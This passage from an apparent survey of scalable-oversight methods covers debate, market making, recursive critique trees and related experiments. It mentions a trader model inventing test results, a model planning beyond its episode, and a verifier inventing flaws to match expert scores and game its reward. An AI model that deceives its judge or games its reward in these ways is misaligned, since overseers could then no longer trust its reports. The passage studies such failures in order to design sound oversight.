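The count includes Bob's questions as well as the judge's. In the doubly-efficient debate of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the judge could settle the same dispute with one judgement, but Bob would first have to check all 970,299 leaves, and the bound counts each check as a question. The logarithmic figure in *Debate is efficient with your time* instead measures how many bits of a transcript the judge reads.

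In practice, human judgement is only partly a black box to a language model. A model that has read many papers may recognise the signs of a bad one, and it can apply what it learned from one paper to the next. Li and colleagues conclude that better protocols will have to use something of this kind. They doubt that the strongest known methods will carry over, because these examine the program that produces the answers, and no such program is available for human judgement.

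*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) shows that a verifier can check a long computation with a single query to a database if the database's answers follow a low-degree polynomial. Any database can be extended to such a polynomial, but the verifier then has to query it at points that don't correspond to any entry. This method doesn't apply to human judgement because those points don't correspond to questions a person could answer.

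### Why long proofs stay out of reach

When every subclaim must be true, each one is a sensitive block by itself. Each must then have weight 1, so the weights total q and ρ^d equals the number of leaves in the tree. With 99 subclaims at each of three levels, Bob would find a single false leaf on average once in 970,299 runs. He would need about 2.9 million runs for a 95% chance of finding it, which is about three times as many judgements as reading every leaf once.

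Splitting the proof in half at every round doesn't help. Each split has a sensitivity of only 2, but a computation of about a million steps needs 20 splits, and their sensitivities multiply to 2^20, which is again about a million.

The lower bound shows that any checker, whatever its method, has to ask about most of the steps if human judgement is a black box. Chen and colleagues cite a similar result from 2025 for protocols with a single prover, where an efficient verifier cannot check an outcome that depends on every answer from an oracle.

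Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring debaters to prove mathematical subclaims in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and to debate only the claims that rest on imprecise evidence. This would work for proofs that can be formalised, but not for the physics arguments from the 2020 trials, which were long chains of informal steps. Even with a single level of 30 such steps, it would take 89 runs to have a 95% chance of finding one error, so the judge might as well check all 30.

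### What is left for Bob to criticise

Bob's only critique in this protocol is that the argument is too fragile. He doesn't say that any subclaim is false, and he gives no reason to doubt the ones he draws. He is like an auditor who picks receipts at random. For a majority vote, a short program that picks subclaims at random could replace him.

Sampling claims instead of judging them removes one of the main worries about debate. Chen and colleagues object that debate needs two equally able models and relies on one of them being truthful. In Li and colleagues' protocol, Bob can be far weaker than Alice, and a program in his place couldn't collude with her.

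Chen and colleagues do without a second debater. Their AI model carries out the whole computation and records every question about human judgement with its answer. It then sends the verifier a short cryptographic fingerprint of the record, so that the model can't change any entry later, and proves that the recorded answers lead to its conclusion. The verifier picks entries at random and checks them with people. If the conclusion would hold even if a fraction ε of the answers were wrong, 2/ε checks limit the chance of accepting a wrong conclusion to about 14%.

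In the example with 66 of 99 subclaims true at every level, overturning the conclusion requires changing at least 17³, or 4,913, leaves. That is about 0.5% of the total, so the verifier would need about 400 checks. The model has much more work to do, because it has to answer all 970,299 leaves. In 190 runs of Li and colleagues' protocol, Alice answers about 56,000 subclaims, because she opens only the branches that Bob draws. Chen and colleagues' method also requires an exact description of the whole computation in advance, while Alice can construct her argument as she goes.

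Bob's ability to find flaws is still useful. Before each debate, he could toss a coin to decide whether to pick subclaims at random throughout or to follow his suspicions. He would keep at least half of the chance that random sampling guarantees, or 1/128 in the three-round example, and would do much better whenever his suspicions were right. An honest Alice with a stable argument would still win, whichever subclaims he picked.

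But the random draw doesn't protect against a misleading split. Alice chooses which 99 papers to list, and she might leave out the ones that disagree. Every subclaim could then be true and the conclusion still false. Li and colleagues deal with this by assuming that the agreed rule rejects any split that people can't easily see is valid. Somebody has to check this in every round, and human debaters in the 2020 trials raised this kind of objection against each other.

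The forum post *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate’s stability construction* examines a related problem, shared errors, in the estimator version. The sampler doesn't need independent evidence to catch lies. If 20 of Alice's 66 papers use the same faulty dataset and a judge would notice the fault in any of them, Bob has a 20 in 66 chance of drawing one. But if judges wouldn't notice the fault, all 20 count as sound. The majority of papers is then a poor guide to the truth, and drawing more papers won't reveal the fault.

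### When the weights are hard to calculate

Li and colleagues describe Bob's strategy as efficient, but its efficiency depends on the rule that combines the subclaims. In a simple majority vote, all the papers Alice counts play the same role, so their weights are equal. Without such symmetry, the linear program may have a constraint for almost every set of subclaims. A computer can instantly list the 1,023 possible sets of ten subclaims, but 99 subclaims form about 6 × 10^29 sets, which is too many to list.

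Bob doesn't have to list every sensitive block. He can start with a few, calculate weights for those, and look for another block whose weights add up to less than 1. If he finds one, he adds it, recalculates the weights, and searches again. Each search requires him to find the set of answers with the lowest total weight whose reversal would change the conclusion.

Researchers in explainable AI study nearly the same problem when they look for the smallest change to an input that would change a model's output, such as what a rejected loan applicant would have needed to do differently to be approved. Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026) collect the known results in *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*. For a weighted vote or a decision tree, a computer can find the smallest change in polynomial time. For a common type of neural network, the problem is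 NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. They also prove that, for simple neural networks and some other models with yes-or-no inputs, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee even a rough approximation unless P equals NP.

The result for weighted votes assumes that every change costs the same. Bob's changes have different costs, so he faces a knapsack problem, like choosing what to pack when items differ in weight and value. This is also hard in the worst case, but standard methods can get as close to the best solution as he likes, and slightly imperfect weights only slightly reduce his chance of a catch.

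A developer can avoid the difficulty by allowing only simple rules, as Li and colleagues assume. That excludes the tempting design in which a language model reads all of Alice's subclaims and decides what conclusion they support. With that design, Bob could not be sure of finding every sensitive block. Alice might find one he had missed and put her false answers there, where his weights could be close to zero.

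## How does market making replace two opposing debaters?

In every design so far, one model defends an answer and another attacks it. Market making replaces them with a predictor and a trader. The predictor estimates what the judge will believe once all the arguments have been made. The trader has no assigned side and writes whatever argument would move that estimate furthest, up or down. The two alternate until the estimate stops moving. *AI safety via market making* (Hubinger, 2020) proposed this method as a variant of AI debate.

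After training, the developer keeps the predictor and discards the trader. If training has worked, the predictor answers a new question with the belief the judge would reach after hearing every relevant argument, without anyone having to make those arguments.

### The procedure and the two losses

The simplest version handles yes-or-no questions:

1. The predictor reads the question and all the arguments so far. It states p_t, the probability of "yes" that it expects the judge to settle on.
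2. The trader, which can query the predictor, adds one argument.
3. Both steps repeat until the prediction settles or the steps run out. The judge then reads all the arguments and gives a final probability, p*.

Each model trains to make its own loss as small as possible at every step:

predictor's loss at step t = −p* × log(p_t) − (1 − p*) × log(1 − p_t)

trader's loss at step t = −|p_(t+1) − p_t|

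The predictor's loss is smallest when its prediction equals the judge's final belief, p*. The trader's loss is minus the size of the change in that prediction after an argument, so the trader does better when the prediction moves further in either direction. The predictor makes no prediction after the last argument, so p* can replace the missing prediction when calculating the trader's loss.

Suppose again that the library versions in the pull request differ but the call works the same way in both. The question is whether the code is correct.

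| Step | Prediction | Trader's argument | Next prediction | Trader's reward | Predictor's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | The documentation belongs to another version of the library, so the function may return a wrong value | 20% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 20% | The library's source code shows that this call works the same way in both versions | 90% | 0.70 | 1.44 |
| 3 | 90% | The tests don't cover very long inputs | 88% (the judge's verdict) | 0.02 | 0.37 |

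The predictor is least accurate at step 2 because it doesn't account for possible replies to the critique. Training on many questions of this kind would lead it to factor in whether a critique has a good answer. Once its prediction stays near 88% after the first argument, the trader earns almost no reward for that argument.

In an ordinary debate about the same code, the verdict depended on whether the author had a turn left to explain. In market making, the model that raised the objection is also rewarded for refuting it.

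### The market analogy

Hubinger arrived at these losses by thinking about a prediction market, where people buy shares that pay $1 if some event happens. Suppose a "yes" share costs 70 cents and a "no" share costs 30 cents. A trader with $30 can't move the price by buying shares, but can change how likely the event is.

If the trader can lower the probability to 20%, $30 buys 100 "no" shares worth 80 cents each, for an expected profit of $50. If the trader can only raise it to 90%, $30 buys about 43 "yes" shares worth 90 cents each, for an expected profit of less than $9. The profit grows with the distance between the current price and the new probability, but at a different rate in each direction.

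A stable price in such a market therefore suggests that nobody knows of an action that would change the event's probability much. In market making, the event is the judge's final opinion and the actions are arguments. The predictor sets the price, as a market maker does on an exchange. If no argument can shift the prediction, it is an estimate of what the judge would believe after hearing every argument, including those nobody has made yet.

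The same method can handle open questions by having the predictor give a probability for every answer the judge might write. The predictor's score then depends on the probability it gave to the judge's actual answer. Hubinger expects the outcome to resemble that of debate, except that the judge in a debate sees only the two positions the debaters choose, while the trader can argue for any position that might convince the judge.

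### Why the trader must not plan ahead

Katja Grace had earlier suggested paying a liar for information whenever it changes your mind. Christiano concluded that this wouldn't work, because a liar who plans ahead would split the information into tiny pieces and collect a payment for each. With the loss above, a trader earns only as much from several small shifts in one direction as from one large shift, so a trader that plans ahead would profit mainly by making the prediction swing back and forth. Hubinger therefore requires both models to be myopic, meaning that each minimizes only its loss at the current step, so the trader gains nothing by saving an argument for later.

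In the discussion below the post, a reader questioned whether that is enough. The reader's example has 100,000 coin flips, and the question is how many came up heads. The models have access to every coin, but the judge can look at only one coin per argument and counts each unseen coin as half a head. A trader that always points to a random unseen coin changes the judge's count by half a head each time, and the predictor can't predict in which direction. The trader keeps earning a reward for each change until the steps run out. If the predictor gave the correct total at once and stuck to it, the trader would earn nothing.

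Hubinger answered that such a trader isn't myopic in the sense he means. It benefits from how its habits have shaped what the predictor expects, whereas a myopic trader would pick the best argument against the current predictor. The reader then asked how anyone would train a model to ignore that effect, and guessed that the scheme wouldn't converge on the truth even with unlimited data. Debate has an advantage here because it is zero-sum, and self-play in zero-sum games has known convergence results. Hubinger agreed that a suitable training method only avoids rewarding foresight and doesn't guarantee that the model lacks it.

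He still sees the requirement as a strength. A debater has to plan within a debate, so a developer who fears it is also planning for later debates or its own deployment must find out how far ahead it plans. He expects market making to be easier to check, because the developer only has to detect whether the model plans over several steps at all. His proposal adds a penalty to both losses for any sign of such planning. The judge looks for these signs with tools for inspecting a model's internals and with the predictor's help, so the predictor would also have to train on questions about oversight.

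### Saved copies of the trader

Market making can borrow cross-examination from debate by saving a copy of the trader with each argument it writes. At a later step, the trader can question this copy or inspect its internal workings.

Suppose the trader invents a test result and the prediction falls from 80% to 30%. At the next step, the trader finds that the saved copy contradicts itself about how it ran the test, and shows this to the judge. The prediction returns to 80%, so the trader earns a reward of 0.50 for exposing the lie, the same as it earned for telling it. As the predictor learns that such lies get exposed, it stops reacting to them, and the trader no longer earns a reward for telling them.

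This protects the judge only against lies that the trader can catch. It also does nothing to keep the predictor honest, and the predictor is the model people will use. Hubinger relies on the penalty for planning ahead to keep the predictor honest.

### Nobody is assigned to defend the truth

Market making keeps debate's incentive to search for what the judge has missed. The trader gains most by finding the missed consideration that would matter most, even when the current prediction is right, so the trader tests correct beliefs too.

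But no model is consistently rewarded for defending the correct answer. An honest debater loses if it doesn't reply to an attack on its position, whereas the trader replies only if that would earn it more reward than anything else it could say next. In the pull request example, a limit of one step would have left the judge believing that correct code was probably wrong, and the trader would still have been rewarded.

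*Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) addresses part of this problem by changing when the reward is calculated. Copies of one model take turns offering information to someone making a decision. After each piece of information, the protocol records what that person would do. At the end, it rewards each piece for how much it improved the decision, minus the cost of producing it. The improvement is judged using everything the person has learned by then. The protocol also extends market making to any kind of decision.

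In one of their examples, the estimated chance of an event starts at 10%. A persuasive claim raises it to 40%, and further context lowers it to 20%. Forecasts are scored by the logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual outcome. If the reward comes immediately, the claim alone earns about 0.31, while the claim and context together earn 0.04, so a seller who knows both will leave out the context. If the reward comes at the end and another copy has supplied the context, the claim earns −0.05 and the context earns 0.09, so the seller has an incentive to correct the claim instead of making it.

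In the equilibrium that Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh characterise, the first model offers information that no later model could profitably add to, once possible replies are taken into account, and the others stay silent. If several offers meet this condition, the first model picks the one that looks most valuable to the person who sees only that offer. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh want the number of turns to be unlimited, because the game isn't zero-sum and a fixed group of models could cooperate to maximise their total reward.

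The equilibrium can still suppress the truth. Suppose a person leans towards option A, but B is better by 1 point. An easily produced argument shows this, a second easily produced argument appears to refute it, and a third refutes the second but takes 100 points to produce. If the first argument appears, some model will profit from making the second, and no model will spend 100 points to gain 1. The first argument would therefore earn −1, so no model makes it. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh hope to prove that the resulting loss can never exceed the number of points needed to defend the right answer. In a debate, the model assigned to B would have its whole reward at stake, so it might produce the third argument.

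### The arguments the judge doesn't read

A second objection in the post's discussion concerns how much the judge must read. In a debate, the debaters lead the judge down one branch of an exponentially large argument tree, and the judge only has to decide which of two arguments is better. In market making, the judge has to reach the right conclusion from the arguments it is given. The judge should not trust the trader's unsupported claims, because the trader does not represent either side.

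The reader who raised this gave the example of adding a list of numbers when each argument may mention only two numbers and their sum. If the list has 1,024 numbers, debaters can keep halving it and reach the disputed part in about ten rounds. In market making, the judge couldn't check a stated sum for half the list, so the trader has to show all 1,023 additions. In complexity terms, debate reaches PSPACE, but market making reaches only NP.

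Hubinger replied that the trader could quote the predictor. For example, the trader could argue that the total is 9,000 because the predictor's estimates are 4,000 for the first half of the list and 5,000 for the second. The judge checks that one addition, however long the list is, and ignores every other kind of argument. If the predictor is fully trained, no argument can profitably move its estimates. They must then be right for lists with a single number, since the trader could otherwise just point to the number. They must also be right for lists of two, because the trader can quote the predictor's correct answers for each part, and so on up to 1,024.

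*Alignment proposals and complexity classes* extends this argument to the class R, which contains every problem that some computer program can settle in a finite time, however long. For a program that always halts with "accept" or "reject", the judge considers only two kinds of argument about the program's current state. One shows that the next step halts with a certain answer. The other shows that the next step leads to a certain new state, and quotes the predictor's answer for that state. Either way, the judge checks only one step, however long the program runs. The first kind of argument refutes any wrong prediction one step before the end. Once those predictions are correct, the second kind refutes any wrong prediction two steps before the end, and so on back to the start.

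The program's memory may be far too large for the judge to read, so this proof allows pointers, which are short labels that stand for a long text and let the judge look up a small part of it. Without pointers, the post proves only that market making reaches EXP, the problems that a computer can solve in exponential time. In that proof, the judge asks about one step and one memory position at a time. These questions stay short because even an exponentially large step number is short when written in digits. EXP contains PSPACE and lies within NEXP, the class that debate reaches with cross-examination.

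Iterated amplification, in which copies of a model answer the subquestions, also reaches R with pointers, so this power doesn't come from the market. Hubinger's follow-up, *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, shows that amplification reaches EXP without pointers. In all these proofs, the judge can question a perfectly trained model about parts of the problem.

The model still makes mistakes during training. The reader pointed out that the trader could quote a wrong prediction, and the judge would then reward the predictor for agreeing with it. Two errors can also support each other. For example, the predictor might justify 8 − 5 = 2 by citing 2 + 5 = 8, and justify 2 + 5 = 8 by citing 8 − 5 = 2. In a debate, the opponent can point out a short circular argument like this because the whole line of argument is visible.

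Adding numbers avoids such circles because every argument refers to a shorter list. Another reader thought that correct answers would spread from short lists to long ones during training, since a judge should trust a half-trained predictor more on simple cases. That seems reasonable for arithmetic, but it is often unclear which of two questions about physics or policy is simpler. Errors also accumulate. The total for 1,024 numbers depends on 2,046 smaller answers, including one for each single number. If each answer has an independent one in 1,000 chance of being wrong, the chance that all are right is about 13%.

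The proof for R therefore has the same limitation as the one for NEXP. It describes a predictor that no argument can improve, but gives no reason to think training would produce one. Without the predictor's answers, the judge can rely only on what the arguments show directly.

### A stable belief can be false

Even perfect training would only produce a model that accurately predicts what the judge would end up believing. A judge may stop changing their mind because they have found the truth, or because the remaining false arguments are more convincing than the true ones. Hubinger acknowledges that market making inherits this problem from debate.

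There may also be no stable belief. In the arithmetic example, the trader could say that it drew two of the 100 numbers at random, that they were 20 and 30, and that the total must be about 2,500. If it had actually picked two of the largest numbers, the true total might be 1,000. A judge who gives this claim even a little weight gives the trader a reason to make it. If the trader can find a persuasive argument against every answer, including the right one, the prediction never settles.

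Hubinger argues that a misleading argument is no longer rewarded if a later argument can undo its effect. That later argument must exist and fit within what the judge reads. Neither condition holds for an obfuscated argument, so the prediction may settle on the wrong answer with no one able to change it.

One participant in the discussion asked about questions that take much longer to settle than any in training, and compared them to asking an educated person in 1690 whether liberal democracy is a good idea. If the judge stops after a fixed number of arguments, the predictor learns an opinion that is still changing and may depend mostly on the judge's background. Hubinger would train only until beliefs converge, but said nobody knows how a predictor would then handle a question that needs more time. He thought, without much confidence, that market making probably has a better end point than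 debate. He liked it mainly because it works with myopic models.

### Experiments with prompted models

The first implementation was small. In *Demonstration of AI Safety via Market Making*, a project for a 2024 course on AI alignment, Holmes showed that openly available language models can play both roles. Holmes did not implement the training steps or claim to measure whether the method works.

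In *From Competition to Coordination*, Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test with 16 models from the GPT, Qwen3 and Llama 3 families. Each model played both the predictor and the trader. The predictor stated a claim, its reasoning and a probability. The trader then wrote one sentence meant to raise or lower that probability as much as possible, and the predictor judged again with the earlier arguments in view. The exchange ended after ten judgements, or once the last three probabilities were within 0.2 of each other.

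The questions had known answers and covered common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), everyday moral dilemmas (Scruples), general knowledge (CommonsenseQA 2.0) and two kinds of moral judgement (ETHICS). Gho and colleagues compared the predictor's last answer with its first. The table gives the average change in accuracy for each family, in per cent:

| Models | TruthfulQA | Scruples | CommonsenseQA 2.0 | ETHICS, commonsense | ETHICS, justice |
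|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT (5) | +2.7 | +1.2 | +1.0 | +1.8 | −1.0 |
| Qwen3 (7) | +6.1 | +6.1 | +6.7 | +6.0 | +10.0 |
| Llama 3 (4) | +5.0 | +1.1 | +0.9 | +0.7 | −0.9 |

The gains behind these averages vary widely. The Qwen3 model with 14 billion parameters gained 20% on the justice questions, while the largest one gained 0.4%. Most of Llama's gain on TruthfulQA came from its 70-billion-parameter model, which improved by 17%. Accuracy fell in 22 of the 80 combinations of model and dataset. Gho and colleagues conclude that medium-sized models benefit most, because small ones can't use the arguments well and large ones have less room to improve. The results for Qwen3 partly fit this conclusion, but its largest model had the biggest gain of all on Scruples.

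These experiments differ from the 2020 proposal in almost every way that matters for oversight. Nobody trained the models on either loss, so the results can't show what behavior the incentives produce. There was also no judge, and the predictor's last answer was the verdict, so the predictor was revising its own opinion instead of predicting a weaker overseer's. The stopping rule is also loose because it counts a sequence of probabilities such as 40%, 50% and 60% as settled, even though the answer changes from "no" to "yes".

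Some of the gain over the baseline might also have come from asking the model to reconsider, even without a trader. The baseline answer came from a single attempt, while the final answer followed at least two more rounds of thinking about the same question. Gho and colleagues do not report a comparison that tests this. They say that market making was up to 8% more accurate than debate, but they do not give the debate scores or the rules the debaters followed. They add in their conclusion that debate sometimes produced the larger improvement over its baseline.

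Gho and colleagues instructed the trader not to make anything up, and they acknowledge assuming that both roles would act in good faith. The 2020 proposal doesn't assume this. Its trader may say anything that moves the prediction, and the protocol relies on later steps to expose false statements.

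## What happens when critics are checked by further critics?

In market making, a misleading argument goes unanswered unless refuting it is the trader's most profitable move. Recursive critique deals with misleading arguments more directly, by having further critics check each critique. This produces a critique tree, with the answer at the top, critiques of the answer below it, critiques of those critiques below them, and so on. Each critique claims that the statement directly above it is flawed, whereas the lower statements in the earlier designs' argument trees support the ones above them.

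### Which statements stand

A statement in the tree stands if no critique of it stands. The judge decides the critiques at the bottom, which have no critiques of their own, and this rule then determines the verdict on everything above them.

The rule comes from argumentation theory. Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, proposed that a rational person can accept an argument if other arguments they accept answer every attack on it. Caminada, in *On the Issue of Reinstatement in Argumentation*, restated this as a way of labelling arguments, where an argument is "in" if everything that defeats it is "out", and "out" if something that defeats it is "in".

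Dung quotes an old saying for the principle that settles such exchanges: "The one who has the last word laughs best". An example from Irving and colleagues shows how this works. Alice says that Alaska is the best place for a holiday, and Bob objects that Bali is better. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Nobody criticises this answer, so it stands. The passport objection therefore falls, Bali stands as a critique of Alaska, and Alaska falls. If Bob hadn't known about the expedited service, those three verdicts would be reversed.

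If critiques form a loop, the rule may not give a single answer. When two critics each accuse the other of misreading a document, Caminada's definition allows either critique to be in and the other out, or both to be undecided. This can't happen in a tree, where each critique attacks only the statement above it.

Even a clear verdict means only that these critics found no objection that held up. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) defines a correct answer as one that survives criticism, for use on maths problems that people can no longer mark reliably. Eight models set each other problems and criticised the answers. A critic must point to a specific flaw, such as a counterexample, that a person can check without following the whole solution. It can also win by showing that the answer leaves out too much to be checked. The critic and the model that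 answered may argue for up to five turns each. Other models then vote on the critique, and a person decides if the vote isn't unanimous.

Among pairs of unrefuted answers to the same question, 4.2% contradicted each other, so at least one answer in each of those pairs was wrong. The rate was 14–18% for pairs involving GPT-3.5, the weakest model, and at most 0.4% for pairs of frontier models. The low figure is encouraging, but it doesn't include cases where both models made the same mistake.

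### One path or every branch

With three critiques of every statement and three levels of critique, the full tree has 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 statements. A debate follows one path through the tree and produces only four statements, the answer and one critique at each level.

Debate can skip the other 36 because each side picks the critique it expects to win with. In the holiday example, Alice can't respond to Bali by suggesting Hawaii, because switching would concede that Bali defeats Alaska. If both sides choose perfectly, the path they take gives the same verdict as the whole tree.

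A critique protocol that can't rely on such choices may have to expand every branch. Even a guide who knew which statements mattered would have to show the judge 16 of the 40 statements to confirm a correct answer. These are the answer, all three critiques of it, one successful reply to each, and all three critiques of each reply. Confirming that an answer is wrong takes at least eight statements.

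The procedure of Wen and colleagues lies in between. A third-level critique and the work it draws on come to seven statements.

### How mistakes at the bottom reach the top

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that the judge decides only the critiques at the bottom, gets each one wrong 10% of the time, and makes these mistakes independently. In a chain with one critique per statement, each level reverses the verdict below it, so the final verdict is wrong 10% of the time, however long the chain is.

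In the tree with 27 critiques at the bottom, the result depends on how many sound critiques there are:

| Tree with three critiques per statement and three levels | Chance of a wrong final verdict |
|---|---|
| Correct answer, one sound critique of every false statement | 54% |
| Correct answer, three sound replies to every critique of it | 6% |
| Wrong answer, one sound critique of every false statement | 13% |

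In the first row, each false critique of the answer has a single sound reply. That reply survives only if the judge rejects all three unsound attacks on it, which happens 73% of the time. Each false critique survives 23% of the time, rather than the remaining 27%, because an unsound reply occasionally defeats it by accident. If any one of the three false critiques survives, it defeats the correct answer. In the second row, a false critique survives only if all three sound replies fail, which happens 2% of the time. Extra branches therefore help when they add several independent refutations and do harm when they mostly add unsound objections.

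Real critics' mistakes are far from independent. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to judge mathematical proofs and accepted a proof only if eight separate passes all accepted it. On 94 test proofs, a single pass accepted 81.4% of the valid ones. Requiring all eight passes lowered this only to 79.4%, whereas it would have fallen to 19% if the passes had made independent mistakes. But 15% of the invalid proofs also got past all eight passes, compared with 23% for a single pass. Repeating the same critic therefore adds much less than using the same number of independent critics would.

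### Does judging get easier at each level?

Wen and colleagues tested this with 32 people who had bachelor's degrees, 22 of them in science or technical subjects. They answered multiple-choice questions, 64 from each of five kinds of test, and wrote critiques and critiques of critiques. The researchers randomly assigned people to levels and allowed 20 minutes per question at each level.

A critic of critiques benefits from the work of four other people, so comparing it with a single answer would be unfair. The main control is a majority vote that takes about the same total effort. For a second-level critique, this means five answers or three first-level critiques. The table shows accuracy in per cent and average minutes spent at each level:

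| Test | Answer | Critique | Critique of critiques | Vote of answers | Vote of critiques | Minutes at each level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49.1 | 58.1 | 60.9 | 55.8 | 60.8 | 18.4, 17.0, 15.8 |
| School maths | 66.3 | 82.5 | 90.6 | 81.8 | 86.6 | 14.6, 14.6, 15.5 |
| Chinese reading | 71.6 | 78.7 | 84.4 | 79.7 | 84.4 | 17.8, 13.9, 10.3 |
| Figure puzzles | 65.0 | 75.0 | 79.7 | 78.1 | 77.1 | 16.7, 16.0, 15.0 |
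| Civil service exam | 69.7 | 84.4 | 85.9 | 83.6 | 84.9 | 16.3, 15.5, 12.6 |

Accuracy rose at every level, and so did people's confidence in four of the five tests. The time taken fell in every test except maths. But much of the gain in accuracy comes from having more people work on each question. Second-level critiques beat single answers by 12 to 24 percentage points, but they beat the vote of five answers by only 2 to 9 points. They beat the vote of three critiques by at most 4 points, which is fewer than three of the 64 questions. The first critique also brought a larger gain than the second in all five tests. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) similarly found that most of debate's benefit came from the critic's opening position.

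Wen and colleagues added a third level for two of the tests. Accuracy rose from 60.9% to 67.2% in English and from 90.6% to 93.8% in maths, and both took about 14 minutes. The best equal-effort votes reached 63.3% and 91.2%, so the third level was again ahead by two or three questions.

Critics also did better in every case than a "naive" vote that counts the answers given at all the earlier levels, so they weren't just following the majority. This vote is easy to beat at the first level, though, because there are only two earlier answers, and when they differ it picks one at random.

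### People judging a model's critiques

For oversight, the more relevant case is a person who judges a model that is better at the task. Wen and colleagues used harder maths questions and an English test for university language students, with answers and critiques from two Qwen2.5 models. They left out questions that a model always or never got right. In the next table, the number in brackets is the model's own accuracy at the level the person was judging:

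| Test and model | Person alone | Judging answers | Judging critiques | Judging critiques of critiques | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, 7 billion parameters | 43.8 | 53.1 (46.1) | 56.3 (47.7) | 54.7 (50.8) | 23.2, 22.9, 23.9, 16.6 |
| Maths, 72 billion | 43.8 | 68.8 (63.3) | 70.3 (61.7) | 65.6 (64.1) | 23.2, 25.4, 21.3, 22.9 |
| English, 7 billion | 34.4 | 59.4 (52.3) | 67.2 (61.7) | 64.1 (64.8) | 22.4, 17.6, 18.1, 16.5 |
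| English, 72 billion | 34.4 | 67.2 (65.6) | 64.1 (65.6) | 71.9 (68.0) | 22.4, 16.6, 15.5, 16.9 |

People did much better with the model's work than alone, and in ten of twelve cases they also did better than the work they were judging. This is the most promising result in the study because people added something even when the model was stronger than they were.

Accuracy fell at the third level in three of the four settings, so the results don't support the idea that each further level makes judging easier. If each setting again had 64 questions, people got one, three and two fewer questions right in those three settings and five more right in the fourth, so overall the third level made almost no difference. The comparison is also with the model's previous level rather than an equal-effort vote, so it doesn't show whether a person who read more of the model's answers would have done as well.

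### Models judging models

When models did all the judging, critiques at every level brought little or no improvement over the first answers on most of the standard datasets Wen and colleagues tried. Gains were small even on the harder questions, which a model got right at least once but less than 70% of the time. On these harder maths problems, the accuracy of Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters rose from 31.7% to 34.6%, 35.2% and 35.9% over the three levels. On difficult science questions, Gemma 2 with nine billion parameters rose from 19.7% to 24.4% with one critique and then fell to 22.6%.

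The researchers then split the results by whether the answers given to the critics were right. When one answer was right and the other wrong, Qwen ended up with the right one 55.5% of the time and Gemma 42.3%. When both were wrong, Qwen found the right answer only 1.1% of the time. Gemma also replaced two right answers with a wrong one in more than a third of cases. Qwen's results were much the same at the higher levels. These critics mostly passed on whatever the level below had agreed on, whether or not it was correct.

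Models can do much better when they only have to check a specific error. Marro and colleagues tested eight models, using a stronger model as a stand-in for the truth. The models judged critiques correctly 88–96% of the time, while the accuracy of their own answers ranged from 16% to 99%. Critics in that setup had to name a particular error, whereas Wen and colleagues asked their critics for a new answer to the whole question.

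### Why sincere critics aren't enough

Under the reading rule, an answer stands when no critique of it stands, even if the critics barely looked for flaws. A false critique also stands if nobody refutes it. Soundness therefore depends on someone having a reason to find valid critiques of wrong answers, and completeness depends on someone having a reason to refute false critiques of correct ones.

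In a debate, each side has a reason to challenge the other's last statement, because it loses if that statement stands. A debater therefore never gains by leaving out a decisive point, though this can't help with flaws that no critic can find. Cooperative critics have no such incentive. If a developer rewards them for agreeing with each other, two critics can do well by repeating the same mistake, and rewarding them for correct answers requires someone to know those answers already.

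The participants in Wen and colleagues' study were trying to answer correctly, so the results are evidence about how hard it is to judge sincere critiques. They provide little evidence about what a model would write after training that rewarded it for getting critiques accepted.

### DeepSeekMath-V2's check on false critiques

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, ran into this problem while training a model to write mathematical proofs. Their verifier reads a proof, lists its flaws and gives a score. A complete and rigorous proof gets 1, a generally sound one with small errors or gaps gets 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one gets 0. Mathematicians scored a sample of proofs on the same scale, and the verifier's reward was at first:

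reward = format × (1 − |verifier's score − experts' score|)

The format term is 1 if the response has the required layout and 0 if it doesn't. The reward doesn't depend on whether the listed flaws are real. If the experts give a proof 0.5, the verifier can earn the full reward by also giving it 0.5 and inventing a gap to justify the score.

The team therefore added a meta-verifier, a model that criticises the verifier's critiques, and trained it to reproduce experts' ratings of them. A critique gets 0 if all the flaws it alleges are false, 0.5 if only some are, and 1 if all are real, accurately described and consistent with the verifier's score. The verifier's old reward is now multiplied by the meta-verifier's rating, so the verifier gets no reward for the invented gap.

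The average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its proof scores stayed just as accurate. However, the meta-verifier that supplied the reward also produced these ratings, so some of the improvement may come from the verifier learning what the meta-verifier accepts.

Kong and colleagues provide a more independent test. They trained one verifier only on whether its verdict was right and another on its reasons as well, then compared both verifiers' verdicts with those of experts. The second verifier rejected 72.1% of invalid proofs, compared with 67.3% for the first, and did slightly better on valid proofs too. The test had 94 proofs, so this difference amounts to fewer than five. The checker that assessed the second verifier's reasons also had the experts' own analysis of each proof, which made checking much easier but limits the method to proofs that experts have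 already marked.

The problem is common. In a separate test by Kong and colleagues with 888 proofs, GPT-5.5 at its highest effort setting rejected 73.3% of the invalid ones, but only 55.1% for reasons that matched the experts'. It also rejected 95 valid proofs, 94 of them because it treated something harmless, such as a conventional omission, as a serious error. A second critic should be able to catch many of these false alarms.

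The meta-verifier in *DeepSeekMath-V2* can't catch flaws that the verifier misses. It is instructed to treat an analysis that reports no errors as reasonable, even if the proof has obvious errors. In a critique tree, it removes false critiques but doesn't add missing ones. Only the comparison with the experts' score penalises the verifier for overlooking a flaw.

### The training loop

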